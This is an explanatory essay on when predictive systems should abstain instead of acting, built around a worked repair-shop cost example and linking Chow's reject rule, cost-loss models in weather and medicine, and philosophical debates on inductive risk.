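# When a predictive system should hold back: abstention where a wrong physical action wastes resources

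## What a forced answer is, and what changes when a system may abstain

In machine learning, abstention is the option of giving no answer, which most predictive systems lack. A system that names the faulty part in a machine or the next compound to test compares the possible answers and returns one for every case it receives. A bad answer that only appears on a screen does little harm until somebody relies on it. But when answers trigger actions, such as fitting a spare part or running a laboratory test, every bad one wastes resources.

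A forced-answer system must give one of its answers for every input. Research on systems that may abstain goes under several names, including "selective prediction" and "learning with a reject option". Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, trace the field to 1970 papers by Chow and by Hellman, while Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, starts from a 1957 paper by Chow. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, adopted the term "selective classification" and described its essence as giving up some answers in return for higher accuracy on the rest.

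### How scores become one answer

A classifier picks an answer from a fixed list. For each input, it computes a raw score for every answer. A common last step, the softmax function, turns these scores into positive numbers that sum to one by raising the constant *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. Raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three candidate parts become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier then returns the answer with the largest number.

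A finite list of numbers always has a largest one (or a tie, which the software breaks), so the procedure always returns an answer, however small that number is. With twenty candidate parts, the largest number can be as little as 5% of the total. Softmax results also don't show when every answer fits poorly, because they depend only on the differences between raw scores. Scores of −8, −9 and −10 produce the same 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 as before. Traditional methods therefore place every test case in one of the classes from training, including cases that belong to none of them, as the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) describes.

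Estimating the chances and choosing what to do are separate jobs, although most software runs them together. *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, a page in the documentation of the widely used Python library scikit-learn, illustrates the difference between estimating how likely rain is tomorrow and deciding whether to take an umbrella. When there are two possible answers, the library's default is to return "yes" if the estimated chance of "yes" is above 0.5. Users can move that cut-off, and in one example, for an insurance company, the best value is around 0.02. But moving it only changes which of the two answers the system gives, and every case still gets an answer.

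### A thousand broken machines

An invented example shows what this can cost. A repair shop has 1,000 broken machines and a system that names the part to replace in each. A replacement costs $300 and a repaired machine is worth $1,000. A wrong replacement gains nothing, since the part is gone and the machine still does not run. Some machines are much easier to diagnose than others:

| Machines | Chance that the top guess is right | Repairs | Wasted parts |
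|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 80% | 160 | 40 |
| 300 | 40% | 120 | 180 |
| 500 | 10% | 50 | 450 |
| **1,000** | | **330** | **670** |

If the shop acts on every answer, it uses 1,000 parts at a cost of $300,000 and gets back 330 working machines worth $330,000, for a net gain of $30,000. That is better than leaving all the machines broken, but 670 of the parts, worth $201,000, repaired nothing. Two thirds of these went into the 500 machines about which the system had the least information. Maintenance engineers call a version of this "no fault found", in which a technician replaces a suspected component, the fault persists, and the removed component later passes its tests.

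### The predictor and the selection function

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) uses a pair of functions, (*f*, *g*), to represent a system that may abstain. The predictor *f* takes an input *x* and returns an answer, as before. The selection function *g* takes the same input and returns 1 or 0.

(*f*, *g*)(*x*) = *f*(*x*) if *g*(*x*) = 1

(*f*, *g*)(*x*) = "don't know" if *g*(*x*) = 0

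A forced-answer system is the special case in which *g* always returns 1. A system abstains when it gives no answer on an input, so that no action follows from a guess. It may still compute the guess internally, because *g* can be added without changing *f*.

In practice *g* usually compares an answer's confidence score with a threshold, and the system acts if the score is at or above it. The score should be higher when the answer is more likely to be right; the largest softmax output is a common choice. The right threshold depends on the resources the action uses and the value of success. This method does not require a fixed list of answers. *Leveraging Data to Say No* (Sarkar, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies it to systems that write image captions, where the possible answers are endless, and takes the confidence score from a second model that measures how well the caption matches the image.

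Two quantities describe how such a pair performs. Coverage is the share of inputs on which the system answers and so acts, or in symbols the average of *g*(*x*). (Work on prediction sets, which return several candidates at once, uses the same word for the chance that the set contains the right one.) Precision is the share of the actions taken that were right. One minus precision is the error rate among answered cases, which much of the literature calls selective risk:

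error rate among answered cases = average of [error(*x*) × *g*(*x*)] ÷ average of *g*(*x*)

Here error(*x*) is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. In the repair shop, forced answering has 100% coverage and 33% precision. A threshold that let through only the 200 easiest machines would give 20% coverage and 80% precision.

For that to work, the confidence score has to pick out the easy machines, and a score can be good or bad in two ways. One is calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches observed frequency. According to scikit-learn's *Probability calibration*, about 80% of the cases that a well-calibrated classifier scores near 0.8 belong to the class in question. The other is ranking quality, which is how well the score places right answers above wrong ones, whatever its scale. Geifman and El-Yaniv point out that a selection function needs only good ranking to hold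 back the worst cases first. Suppose the system scored the three groups of machines 0.99, 0.90 and 0.70. The numbers would be far too high, but a threshold of 0.95 would still isolate the best group. If the system instead scored every machine 0.33, it would be perfectly calibrated over the thousand, since 330 of the top guesses are right, but the shop could not use the scores to tell the machines apart.

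### Abstaining, answering "no" and refusing

Abstaining is different from giving a negative answer. In *CHASE* (2026), the system labels a sequence of measurements "connected" or "not connected", or abstains when its acceptance score falls below a threshold. An abstention can be wasteful, but unlike a "not connected" label, it makes no claim that could be wrong. The terminology is confusing because machine learning calls abstention the "reject option", while in the theory of three-way decisions "rejection" means deciding "no". For example, *Three-way Decisions with Evaluative Linguistic Expressions* (2023) lists acceptance, rejection and a non-committed decision as separate outcomes.

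Abstaining has an advantage even for the many systems that can already give a harmless answer, such as "replace nothing" in the repair shop. Neither response uses a part, but "replace nothing" is a claim that the machine has no faulty part, so someone will close the job and send the machine back. If the system abstains, the machine stays on the bench as an open case and can be tested further. Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025), in *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know*, give the example of a doctor with contradictory test results, who may decline to make a diagnosis and order new tests. Nobody would have ordered those tests if the doctor had declared the patient healthy. A system can also keep the prediction it withholds. In *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), which concerns identifying molecules from mass spectra, a withheld prediction can remain on file as a lower-confidence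 candidate for an expert to examine. If the shop never returned to its open cases, most of this advantage would disappear, and the only remaining benefit would be that its records don't describe undiagnosed machines as free of faults.

Research on language models uses "abstention" more broadly. In *Know Your Limits*, Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024) define it as the refusal to answer a query and recognise three grounds for it: the query has no clear answer, the model is not confident enough, or answering would conflict with human values. The third ground covers harmful requests, which a system may refuse even when it understands them and is certain how to carry them out. Better information about the task would not normally change that refusal, whereas an abstention for lack of confidence should end as soon as the missing information arrives.

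Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, considers a robot told to "Put a bolt in tray 1" in a work cell that stocks three types of bolt. The robot should ask which type. It should refuse an instruction that breaks a safety rule or needs a tool the robot lacks. Derner gives 3 penalty points for refusing an ambiguous instruction, 2 for asking about an unsafe one, and none for the correct response to either.

A random guess is not an abstention either, because it uses up a part like any other answer. If the shop's list held ten parts, a random pick would be right one time in ten, as often as the system's top guess is on the 500 hardest machines. A guess with a warning attached is still not an abstention if the replacement goes ahead anyway. For a system that controls an action, the test is whether the action follows. Abstention is harder to identify in language models, because someone has to interpret the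 text they produce. *AbstentionBench* (2025) uses a second model as a judge and instructs it to count "I don't know" and objections to the question itself as abstentions, but not answers that accept the question as written without adequate caveats.

### Ambiguity and novelty

Hendrickx and colleagues identify two main grounds for holding back. The first is ambiguity, where several answers fit the input. A worn bearing and a bent shaft, for example, may produce the same vibration. If the system measures only vibration, it cannot learn to tell them apart, however many past repairs it is trained on. The survey also counts as ambiguity the errors of a predictor that is too simple, such as one that draws a straight boundary between two faults when the true boundary curves. More data will not fix those errors either. Ruggieri and Pugnana limit ambiguity to randomness in the cases themselves and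 treat the choice of model as a separate problem. Their narrower definition is useful in practice because a new measurement can distinguish the bearing from the shaft, whereas correcting the straight boundary requires a better model.

The second reason to abstain is novelty, when the input is unlike anything in the system's training data. In the repair shop, a machine from a new manufacturer would be an example. Hendrickx and colleagues list other sources of novelty, including broken sensors, gradual change in the cases that arrive and inputs designed to mislead the system. Ruggieri and Pugnana mention a medical system that withholds predictions for patients younger than any in its training data.

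One selection function may not catch both ambiguity and novelty. Ambiguity tends to show in the predictor's scores, as two or more answers with similar numbers, but novelty may not show there at all. A classifier that has learned only the boundary between bearing faults and shaft faults can place an unfamiliar machine far from that boundary and return a score close to 1. To detect novelty, *g* has to measure how near the input lies to the training cases. Hendrickx and colleagues note that such a filter can run before the predictor and work with any predictor. However, it is poorly suited to detecting ambiguity because it doesn't use the predictor's output.

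### Why a wrong action differs from a wrong sentence

In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) distinguish informational failures from operational ones. They write about software agents that act through tools such as databases and payment services. When a chatbot gives wrong advice, the user can notice the error and discard the text before anything outside the conversation has changed, but a payment or a deleted record persists whatever the agent writes next. The two kinds of failure overlap, since a technician who follows wrong written advice wastes the same $300 part. The important difference is whether anyone checks the answer before the action starts, and automation often removes that person.

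Undoing a physical action takes more physical work, when it is possible at all. *Physical AI* (2026) describes a robot whose grip slips while it is opening a vial. Moving the arm back does not restore the earlier situation, because the cap may have shifted and the threads may have partly disengaged. Mixing the wrong reagent is worse, because restoring an earlier version of the software will not separate the liquids. *HarnessPAI* (2026) gives the example of a robot arm in a simulated kitchen, which may knock over a pot and make the task unrecoverable. Both papers conclude that a system should check for errors before a risky step, while it can still correct them, instead of relying on another attempt.

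Many wrong actions are milder than this. A technician can sometimes take the wrong part back out and return it to the shelf undamaged. The hour of work is still lost, and the shop could have used the bench during that hour to repair another machine.

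## How costs set the confidence needed to act

The repair shop can set the cost of a wasted part against what a repair would earn. Let *p* be the chance that the top guess is right, *V* the value of a successful repair and *C* the cost of trying, which the shop pays whether or not the guess is right. *F* is the value of the fallback, meaning whatever the shop does with a machine it sets aside. If the shop acts, it gains *V* with probability *p* and pays *C* every time, for an average of *pV* − *C*. If it abstains, it gets *F*. It should therefore act when

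*pV* − *C* > *F*, which is the same as *p* > (*C* + *F*) ÷ *V*

In the example, *V* is $1,000 and *C* is $300. A machine left on the bench earns nothing, so *F* is zero and the threshold is 0.30.

| Machines | Chance that the top guess is right | Average gain from acting on one | Gain from acting on all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 80% | $500 | $100,000 |
| 300 | 40% | $100 | $30,000 |
| 500 | 10% | −$200 | −$100,000 |

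With a threshold of 0.30, the shop acts on half the machines and nets $130,000. The forced-answer system also acts on the other half, where it loses as much as the easiest machines earned, and nets $30,000. The shop should still try the 300 machines in the middle row, although most of those replacements will fail, because acting only when a guess is more likely right than wrong would give up $30,000.

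These are averages, so they suit a shop that makes the same kind of decision many times. If one bad outcome could bankrupt the shop, its dollar cost would understate how bad it is.

### Chow's rule

The same threshold appears in the earliest work on abstention, in different units. Chow (1957) studied machines that read printed characters. The designer assigns a weight to each consequence of the machine's decisions, and the best machine has the lowest expected loss. Highleyman (1962) described a simple case with one cost for every error, a smaller cost for every rejection (abstention), and no cost for a right answer.

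Suppose an error costs 1 and a rejection costs *d*. An answer with probability *p* of being right has an expected cost of 1 − *p*, so the system should answer when 1 − *p* is no more than *d*, which means *p* is at least 1 − *d*. This is known as Chow's rule, after *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970). *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (Inácio, Cerqueira and colleagues, 2026) still uses it as a starting point for deciding which forecasts to withhold.

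We convert the shop's figures by measuring how far each outcome falls short of a successful repair, which earns the shop $700. A wrong replacement loses $300, which is $1,000 short of a success, and an abstention earns nothing, which is $700 short. Dividing both shortfalls by $1,000 gives an error cost of 1 and a rejection cost, *d*, of 0.7, so the threshold is again 0.30. The rejection cost is high because it includes the profit the shop gives up when it leaves alone a machine it could have repaired.

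Chow's rule in this form assigns every error the same cost. Hendrickx and colleagues allow separate costs for correct, rejected and wrong predictions, and *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) gives the rule for any table of costs. The system finds the answer with the lowest expected loss, then rejects the case if that loss exceeds the cost of rejection. The best answer to act on may not be the most likely one. Suppose a machine has a 50% chance of needing a $300 motor and a 40% chance of needing a $50 belt, and a successful repair is worth $1,000. After subtracting the price of the part, trying the motor is worth $200 on average and trying the belt is worth $350, so the technician should fit the belt.

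A threshold calculated from costs also requires the confidence score *p* to be a calibrated probability, not just to rank predictions well. The scores of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.70 in the earlier example are well ranked but inflated, so they would all clear 0.30 and the shop would be back to forced answering. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

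### When a wrong action does damage

So far a wrong replacement has wasted a part and done no other harm. Now let *D* be the extra damage from a wrong action, such as a new part that burns out the circuit board. The shop suffers it with probability 1 − *p*, so it should act when

*pV* − *C* − (1 − *p*)*D* > *F*

Collecting the terms in *p* gives the threshold:

*p* > (*C* + *D* + *F*) ÷ (*V* + *D*)

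With *D* at $2,000 and *F* still zero, the threshold is 2,300 ÷ 3,000, or about 0.77. Only the 200 easiest machines meet it, and acting on them earns a net $20,000 after 40 damaging mistakes. The forced-answer system makes 670 damaging mistakes and loses $1.31 million. A shop that abstained but kept its old threshold of 0.30 would lose $310,000, because acting on the 300 machines in the middle group would now cost far more than it earned.

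### When to answer every case

Cheaper actions lower the threshold. If parts cost $50, the threshold falls to 0.05 and even the hardest machines are worth trying, at an average gain of $50 each. The forced-answer system nets $280,000. A shop that still set those 500 machines aside would net $255,000, losing $25,000 to over-abstention, which means holding back when acting would have been worth the cost.

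A short list of candidates can make abstention unnecessary. If the right part is always one of ten candidates, the most likely one has at least a 10% chance of being right. With any threshold below 0.10, a system that knows the true probabilities therefore never has a reason to abstain, and a selection function would only add expense.

Inaction can also cost money, which makes *F* negative. Suppose a contract fines the shop $250 for every machine it has not tried to repair by Friday. *F* is then −$250 and the threshold drops to 0.05, so the shop should try to repair every machine. If the fine instead applies to every machine still broken on Friday, a failed attempt incurs it too. The $250 then counts as both *D* and −*F*, the threshold is 300 ÷ 1,250, or 0.24, and the shop should not attempt the 500 hardest machines.

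A valuable fallback raises the threshold. If a dealer paid $150 for each broken machine that nobody had opened, *F* would be $150 and the threshold 0.45. The shop should then sell the 300 machines in the middle group. A paid inspection can also be the fallback, with *F* equal to the inspection's value minus its fee.

### The same rule in weather and medicine

Meteorologists call their version the cost-loss model. *Firm Behavior in the Face of Severe Weather* (Howard, Klockow-McClain and colleagues, 2021) traces it to a 1952 paper by Thompson. A user should take protective action when the probability *p* of damaging weather exceeds *C* ÷ *L*, the cost of protection divided by the loss it would prevent. *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?* (Jewson, Scher and Messori, 2020) derives this rule for the organiser of an outdoor event. Cancelling costs *C* whatever the weather. Going ahead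 costs *L* if the weather is bad, or *pL* on average, so the organiser should cancel when *p* exceeds *C* ÷ *L*. This is the shop's rule with the avoided loss as *V* and no fallback value.

CAWCR, an Australian centre for weather and climate research, points out that a user with no forecast can only protect every time or never, whichever is cheaper on average. A forecast is worth most, by its measure, when the cost-loss ratio equals the long-run frequency of the bad weather. The repair shop is close to that point, because its threshold is 0.30 and its guesses are right 33% of the time overall. Replacing everything therefore barely saves money, and being able to tell the machines apart adds $100,000. If parts cost $50, that ability adds nothing, because the shop would act on every machine anyway.

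Howard and colleagues surveyed nearly 500 firms around Dallas and Fort Worth about tornado warnings. They found that 19% of firms would take steps that cost them money, such as suspending work, if told there was a 25% chance of a tornado. The share rose to 51% at a 50% chance and 84% at 100%. With an ordinary warning that gave no probability, 80% would act, although about 70% of such warnings are false alarms. Howard and colleagues estimate that adding probabilities would save US firms $2.3 billion to $7.6 billion a year. The questions were hypothetical, and firms may well behave differently when a tornado threatens. But the spread of answers fits the cost-loss model, in which firms with different costs need different thresholds for acting.

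In medicine the action is a treatment. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, restate the classic formula of Pauker and Kassirer. *B* is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and *H* is the net harm of treating one who does not. Treatment is worthwhile when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*, so the threshold is

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + *B* ÷ *H*)

In the shop, *B* is the $700 profit on a successful repair and *H* is the $300 part, and the formula returns 0.30.

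Doctors have not used this model much. Djulbegovic and colleagues report that its thresholds have generally seemed implausibly far from those at which doctors treat. One of their explanations is double counting. For example, when a doctor decides whether a patient should stay on blood thinners to prevent another clot, defining the "disease" as the new clot counts it twice, once as the probability of disease and again as the harm that treatment prevents. Djulbegovic and colleagues avoid this by treating the underlying condition as certain and asking how high the risk of a new clot must be to justify treatment. When the harms count equally, that risk is the harm of the treatment divided by the share of clots it prevents. A repair shop would make a similar mistake if it calculated its $1,000 by averaging over all past attempts, including failed ones, because multiplying by *p* would then count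 the failures twice.

An action can also fail even when the diagnosis is right. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a drug that prevents one heart attack in ten but gives 1% of patients an equally serious side effect. The drug is worth taking only for people whose risk of a heart attack is above 10%. If it prevented one in five, the threshold would be 5%. Likewise, if the right part fixed the machine only 90% of the time, *V* would fall to $900 and the shop's threshold would rise to 0.33.

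### When parts run short

The threshold of 0.30 assumes that the shop can buy as many parts as it wants at $300. Suppose instead that it has 300 parts and cannot get more before the customers want their machines back. The order in which it uses them now matters:

| How the shop uses 300 parts | Expected repairs | Net gain |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 99 | $9,000 |
| First come, first served, but only above 0.30 | 168 | $78,000 |
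| Best chances first | 200 | $110,000 |

All three policies spend $90,000 on the same number of parts, but they leave different machines without one. In the best-first policy, the last part goes to a machine with a 40% chance, where it earns $100 on average after its purchase price. Using that part on another machine gives up this $100 as well as the $300 purchase price, so the real cost of a part is $400 and the threshold rises to 0.40. With only 150 parts in stock, every part could go to a machine with an 80% chance, which would raise the real cost to $800 and the threshold to 0.80. A wasted part therefore costs the expected value of the repair it displaces, which can be much more than the purchase price.

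Franc and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. When a system must answer at least a fixed share of its cases, it makes the fewest errors by answering those with the lowest expected loss first. If many cases tie at the cut-off, it answers only some of them, chosen at random if necessary. In the shop, 300 machines tie at 40% and 100 parts remain for them, so each machine has a one-in-three chance of getting a part. The shop's stock sets a maximum number of actions rather than a minimum, but the order is the same.

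Working best-first is simple when all the machines are already on the bench. If they arrive one at a time, the shop has to estimate how many easy ones are still to come. If it expects too many, it will save parts for machines that never arrive and end the week with those parts unused.

### When waiting pays

A shop may be unable to return a part once it is fitted, but it can still repair an untouched machine tomorrow, so it may be worth waiting if more information is coming. Suppose the manufacturer will publish a bulletin tomorrow that shows whether each guess is right, though not what else might be wrong. Waiting a day costs the shop $100 per machine, but it then buys a part only when the bulletin confirms the guess, and earns $700 each time that happens.

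| Chance that the guess is right | Act now | Wait a day | Leave the machine | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $500 | $460 | $0 | Act |
| 40% | $100 | $180 | $0 | Wait |
| 10% | −$200 | −$30 | $0 | Leave |

There are now two thresholds. Below about 0.14 the machine is not worth the delay, and above about 0.67 the bulletin would save too few parts to justify it. Pauker and Kassirer found the same pattern for medical tests in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (1980). A doctor should withhold treatment below a "testing threshold", treat at once above a "test-treatment threshold", and order the test only in between. Information that cannot change the decision has no value. In an example from the National Academies Press, the probability of disease is 0.98 after an abnormal exercise test and 0.76 after a normal one. A doctor who would treat at either probability has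 no reason to order the test.

Economists developed the argument for decisions about land. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) shows that the prospect of learning more about the consequences of irreversible development strengthens the case for postponing it, even for a planner indifferent to risk. The OECD defines "quasi-option value" as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment, and lists uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn as necessary conditions. Without irreversibility, for example if the shop could return wrong parts for a full refund with no labour lost, it would gain nothing by waiting for the bulletin.

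The value of waiting also depends on whether information arrives with time, and often it does not. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, notes that Arrow and Fisher assumed it would, whether or not anyone built on the land. If a shop can find out whether a part is faulty only by replacing it, waiting costs money and the shop learns nothing by waiting, while a failed attempt has some value because it rules out one candidate.

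The value of waiting depends on both today's probability and how much the forecast is likely to change. Jewson and colleagues extend their example to an organiser who can cancel Saturday's event cheaply on Thursday, or at a higher price on Friday after a better forecast. On real temperature forecasts, their method led to better decisions overall than three simpler schemes, although the best of those schemes beat it under some cost settings.

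### When nobody knows the costs

These calculations require *V*, *C*, *D* and *F*, which people rarely know. Franc and colleagues add that errors and rejections may be measured in different units. A hospital, for example, would have to compare a missed illness with an hour of a specialist's time.

One response is to set a target instead, such as a maximum error rate among answered cases. The choice of target still affects costs. *On Discriminative Learning of Prediction Uncertainty* (Franc and Prusa, 2019) proves that the best strategy for a target error rate uses the same kind of threshold as the best strategy for a rejection cost, and derives the relation between the two. A shop that allowed at most 20% of its replacements to be wrong would act on only the 200 easiest machines. At the original prices, it would forgo $30,000, even if nobody had calculated the loss.

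Asking people for the threshold directly is often easier. Vickers and colleagues imagine a doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer. This threshold of 10% implies that the doctor considers missing such a cancer nine times as bad as doing an unnecessary biopsy. A shop manager who would use up to three parts to get one working machine has a threshold of about 0.33, close to the 0.30 calculated from the prices.

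Howard and colleagues work backward from the probability at which firms act to the value they have to protect. Taking an average response cost of about $13,000, they conclude that a firm that first acts at a 25% chance of a tornado must have about $52,000 to protect. That follows only if firms understood the 25% as their own chance of being hit. Elsewhere in the calculation, Howard and colleagues treat it as the chance of a tornado in the surrounding area, and put a given firm's chance of being hit at about 1/68 of that. Stated thresholds can be used to infer costs only when everyone agrees on what the probability refers to.

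An exact threshold may also be unnecessary. Vickers and Elkin introduced a way to check this in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). For each threshold *t* in a plausible range, the analyst calculates the net benefit of acting on the cases that score above it:

net benefit = (right actions ÷ all cases) − (wrong actions ÷ all cases) × *t* ÷ (1 − *t*)

The last factor converts wrong actions into the same unit as right ones. The analyst then compares the result with acting on everyone and acting on no one. In a hypothetical biopsy study, Vickers and colleagues find that a prediction model does better than both policies at every threshold from about 3% up to 20%, the highest they consider reasonable. Doctors who prefer different thresholds in that range can therefore still agree to use the model.

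The repair shop can run the same kind of check on the price of a part:

| Cost of a part | Act on all 1,000 | Act on the best 500 | Act on the best 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | **$280,000** | $255,000 | $150,000 |
| $200 | $130,000 | **$180,000** | $120,000 |
| $300 | $30,000 | **$130,000** | $100,000 |
| $500 | −$170,000 | $30,000 | **$60,000** |

Acting on the best 500 is the right policy at any price between $100 and $400, so the manager needs only a rough estimate of the price. Most real systems produce a continuous range of scores, so a small change in cost always changes some decisions. But these cases are near the threshold, where acting and abstaining are worth almost the same. If the true threshold is 0.30 and the shop uses 0.35, it loses at most $50 on each machine it wrongly sets aside.

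The damage from a wrong part, *D*, is harder to guess. With parts at $300, the 300 machines in the middle group are no longer worth trying once *D* exceeds about $167, while the 200 easiest remain worthwhile up to $2,500. Suppose the shop thinks a wrong part does either $100 or $1,000 of damage. Acting on the middle group would gain $12,000 if the low figure is right and lose $150,000 if the high one is. The shop would have to be about 93% sure of the low figure before trying those machines.

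## Who should decide to withhold: the predictor or the person who acts

The right threshold depends on costs that the people who build a predictor often don't know. The people who do know them, such as a repair shop manager, may see only the predictor's output. Philosophers have long argued over a similar division of labour between the scientist who assesses a hypothesis and the people who act on it.

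### Avoiding error or gaining truth

The mathematician William Clifford made the classic case for holding back. Clifford (1877), in *The Ethics of Belief*, describes a shipowner who doubts that his old ship is seaworthy, talks himself out of it because a refit would be expensive, and sends her to sea full of emigrants, where she sinks. Clifford considers that the owner would have been just as guilty had she arrived safely, because he had no right to be confident on the evidence he had. Oliveira, in *Clifford, William Kingdon*, quotes the general principle that "it is wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone, to believe anything upon insufficient evidence."

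In *The Will to Believe*, the philosopher William James (1896) answered that gaining truth and avoiding error are separate aims. Someone who believes nothing makes no mistakes but also learns nothing. James compares Clifford to a general who would keep his soldiers out of battle forever to spare them a single wound. He accepts waiting for evidence when little is at stake, but points out that some choices are forced. Someone told to go out either with an umbrella or without one can avoid the choice by staying at home, but someone who must either accept a truth or go without it has no third option.

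In the repair shop, the system can decline to name the faulty part, but the shop must still decide whether to replace a part today. Leaving the machine on the bench also has consequences, which is why the threshold formula includes a value for the fallback.

### How strong the evidence must be

Clifford's principle does not specify how much evidence is sufficient. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argues that the amount depends on ethics:

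1. Scientists, as scientists, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough.
3. How strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be, in ethical terms.
4. Scientists, as scientists, therefore make value judgments.

Rudner compares the hypothesis that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the hypothesis that a batch of belt buckles is sound. We would want much stronger evidence before accepting the one about the drug. Statistical tests also require a decision about how much evidence is enough. The 5% level is a convention, and a researcher who uses it accepts a one-in-twenty chance of reporting an effect when there is none.

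Audi (1982), in *On the Moral Neutrality of Scientific Acceptance*, disputes the third step. Scientists could adopt a standard in advance on purely scientific grounds. For example, they could accept no hypothesis with a probability below 0.99, and apply that rule without weighing the practical consequences each time. Accepting a hypothesis is also different from acting on it. A scientist may accept that a drug is safe and still oppose its general use until it has been tested further.

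Audi's reply depends on that gap between accepting and acting. If a robot fits whatever part the predictor selects, there is no gap, and Rudner's third step applies to the predictor even if it fails for scientists. Whoever chose the threshold also judged how bad it is to waste a part, perhaps without noticing.

### One hypothesis, several uses

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) agrees with Rudner that accepting a hypothesis would require a judgment about the costs of error, but concludes that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all, because they cannot know what those costs will be. His example is the hypothesis that a batch of vaccine is free from active polio virus. A physician wants to inoculate a child and a veterinarian wants to inoculate a pet monkey. The evidence may be strong enough for the monkey but not for the child, and a scientist cannot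 tell from the hypothesis which use is intended. Applying the strictest standard to everyone would not help, because it would be too strict for every user with less at stake.

Jeffrey sees two solutions. The scientist can either report the probability and let the physician and the veterinarian each decide, or make a separate decision for each use.

The same conflict arises if a second repair shop uses the same predictor on an identical set of machines but pays $600 for each part. Its threshold is 0.60, compared with 0.30 for the first shop. Acting on a 40% guess is worthwhile for the first shop but loses the second shop $200 on average.

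| Threshold built into the predictor | Net gain with $300 parts | Net gain with $600 parts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | $130,000 | −$20,000 |
| 0.60 | $100,000 | $40,000 |
| None; each shop applies its own | $130,000 | $40,000 |

No single threshold is right for both shops. A threshold of 0.40 or below gives the second shop 300 guesses that lose it $60,000, while a higher one withholds guesses that would earn the first shop $30,000. The second shop's problem is easier to fix, because if each answer comes with its score, that shop can ignore everything below 0.60. The first shop cannot use guesses that the predictor never released.

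Jeffrey admits that his proposal needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence confers probability on a hypothesis, and that it looks nothing like ordinary science, in which textbooks state the laws of electrodynamics without probabilities. These problems are less serious for a repair predictor, whose estimates can be checked against the results of thousands of similar repairs.

### Judgments inside a probability

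Rudner had anticipated the suggestion that scientists should only report probabilities. He argues that to state that a hypothesis has probability *p* is to accept another hypothesis, namely that the probability is *p*, so the scientist still has to make a value judgment. Jeffrey replies that accepting that hypothesis is no more a scientist's job than accepting any other. He concedes that Rudner's objection might be fatal to the probabilistic view of science, but insists that it would not rescue the view that scientists accept hypotheses.

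Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, makes a more concrete case against Jeffrey. "Inductive risk" is the philosopher Carl Hempel's term for the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Douglas argues that scientists take such risks long before they have a result to report. Her main example is a 1978 study of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, by toxicologists at Dow Chemical. Pathologists had to decide which growths in the livers of female rats were tumours. Experts evaluated the same slides in 1978, 1980 and 1990 and reached different counts each time. In 1990 the seven pathologists could not agree and settled the classifications by majority vote.

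Calling every borderline growth harmless would make dioxin look safer than it is and could lead to weak regulation, while calling them all cancerous could impose needless costs on industry. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would not have removed the problem, because the livers of rats on higher doses showed other damage that an expert would recognise. A regulator who receives only the final figures cannot see or reverse these choices. Douglas concludes that scientists must themselves weigh the foreseeable consequences of error.

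Repair records contain borderline cases too. Suppose that of 100 similar replacements, 36 clearly worked, 56 clearly failed, and 8 got the machine running for only a month. The system will report a probability of 0.36 or 0.44, depending on how somebody labelled those eight. Neither of our two shops would change its decision, because both figures lie between their thresholds of 0.30 and 0.60. But a shop that paid $400 for parts would have a threshold of 0.40, so the labels would determine whether it acted. Douglas's objection therefore matters most for cases near a user's threshold. The builder can partly meet it by reporting both figures and explaining the difference.

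The choice of training method can also favour some users. Levinstein's *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* discusses strictly proper scoring rules, which penalise inaccurate probabilities so that forecasters expect the lowest penalty when they state what they believe. Many rules have this property, and he argues that the right one depends on the decisions a person expects to face. A builder whose users have thresholds around 0.30 has reason to penalise errors near 0.30 more heavily than errors near 0.90. Even a builder who leaves every decision to the users therefore has to guess something about what they will decide.

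### Suspending judgment as an answer

The philosopher Isaac Levi rejected both Rudner's position and Jeffrey's. Levi (1960), in *Must the Scientist Make Value Judgments?*, argues that scientists do accept hypotheses, but by the standards of inquiry rather than their own preferences. Levi (2016), in *How infallible but corrigible full belief is possible*, also amends James's pair of aims, holding that we should seek information and avoid error. Truth alone is too easy to get, since "some part of this machine is faulty" is almost certainly true but of little use to a technician.

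Levi's book *Gambling with Truth* (1967) turns this into a rule, which Seidenfeld, in *A retrospective on Isaac Levi*, summarises. The inquirer lists *k* possible answers, gives each a probability, and chooses a degree of boldness *b* between 0 and 1. The inquirer then rejects every answer for which

probability < *b* ÷ *k*

and believes that the truth is among the answers that remain. Keeping an answer open adds its probability to the chance of being right, but gives up 1/*k* of the information on offer. Boldness is the weight the inquirer puts on information relative to truth.

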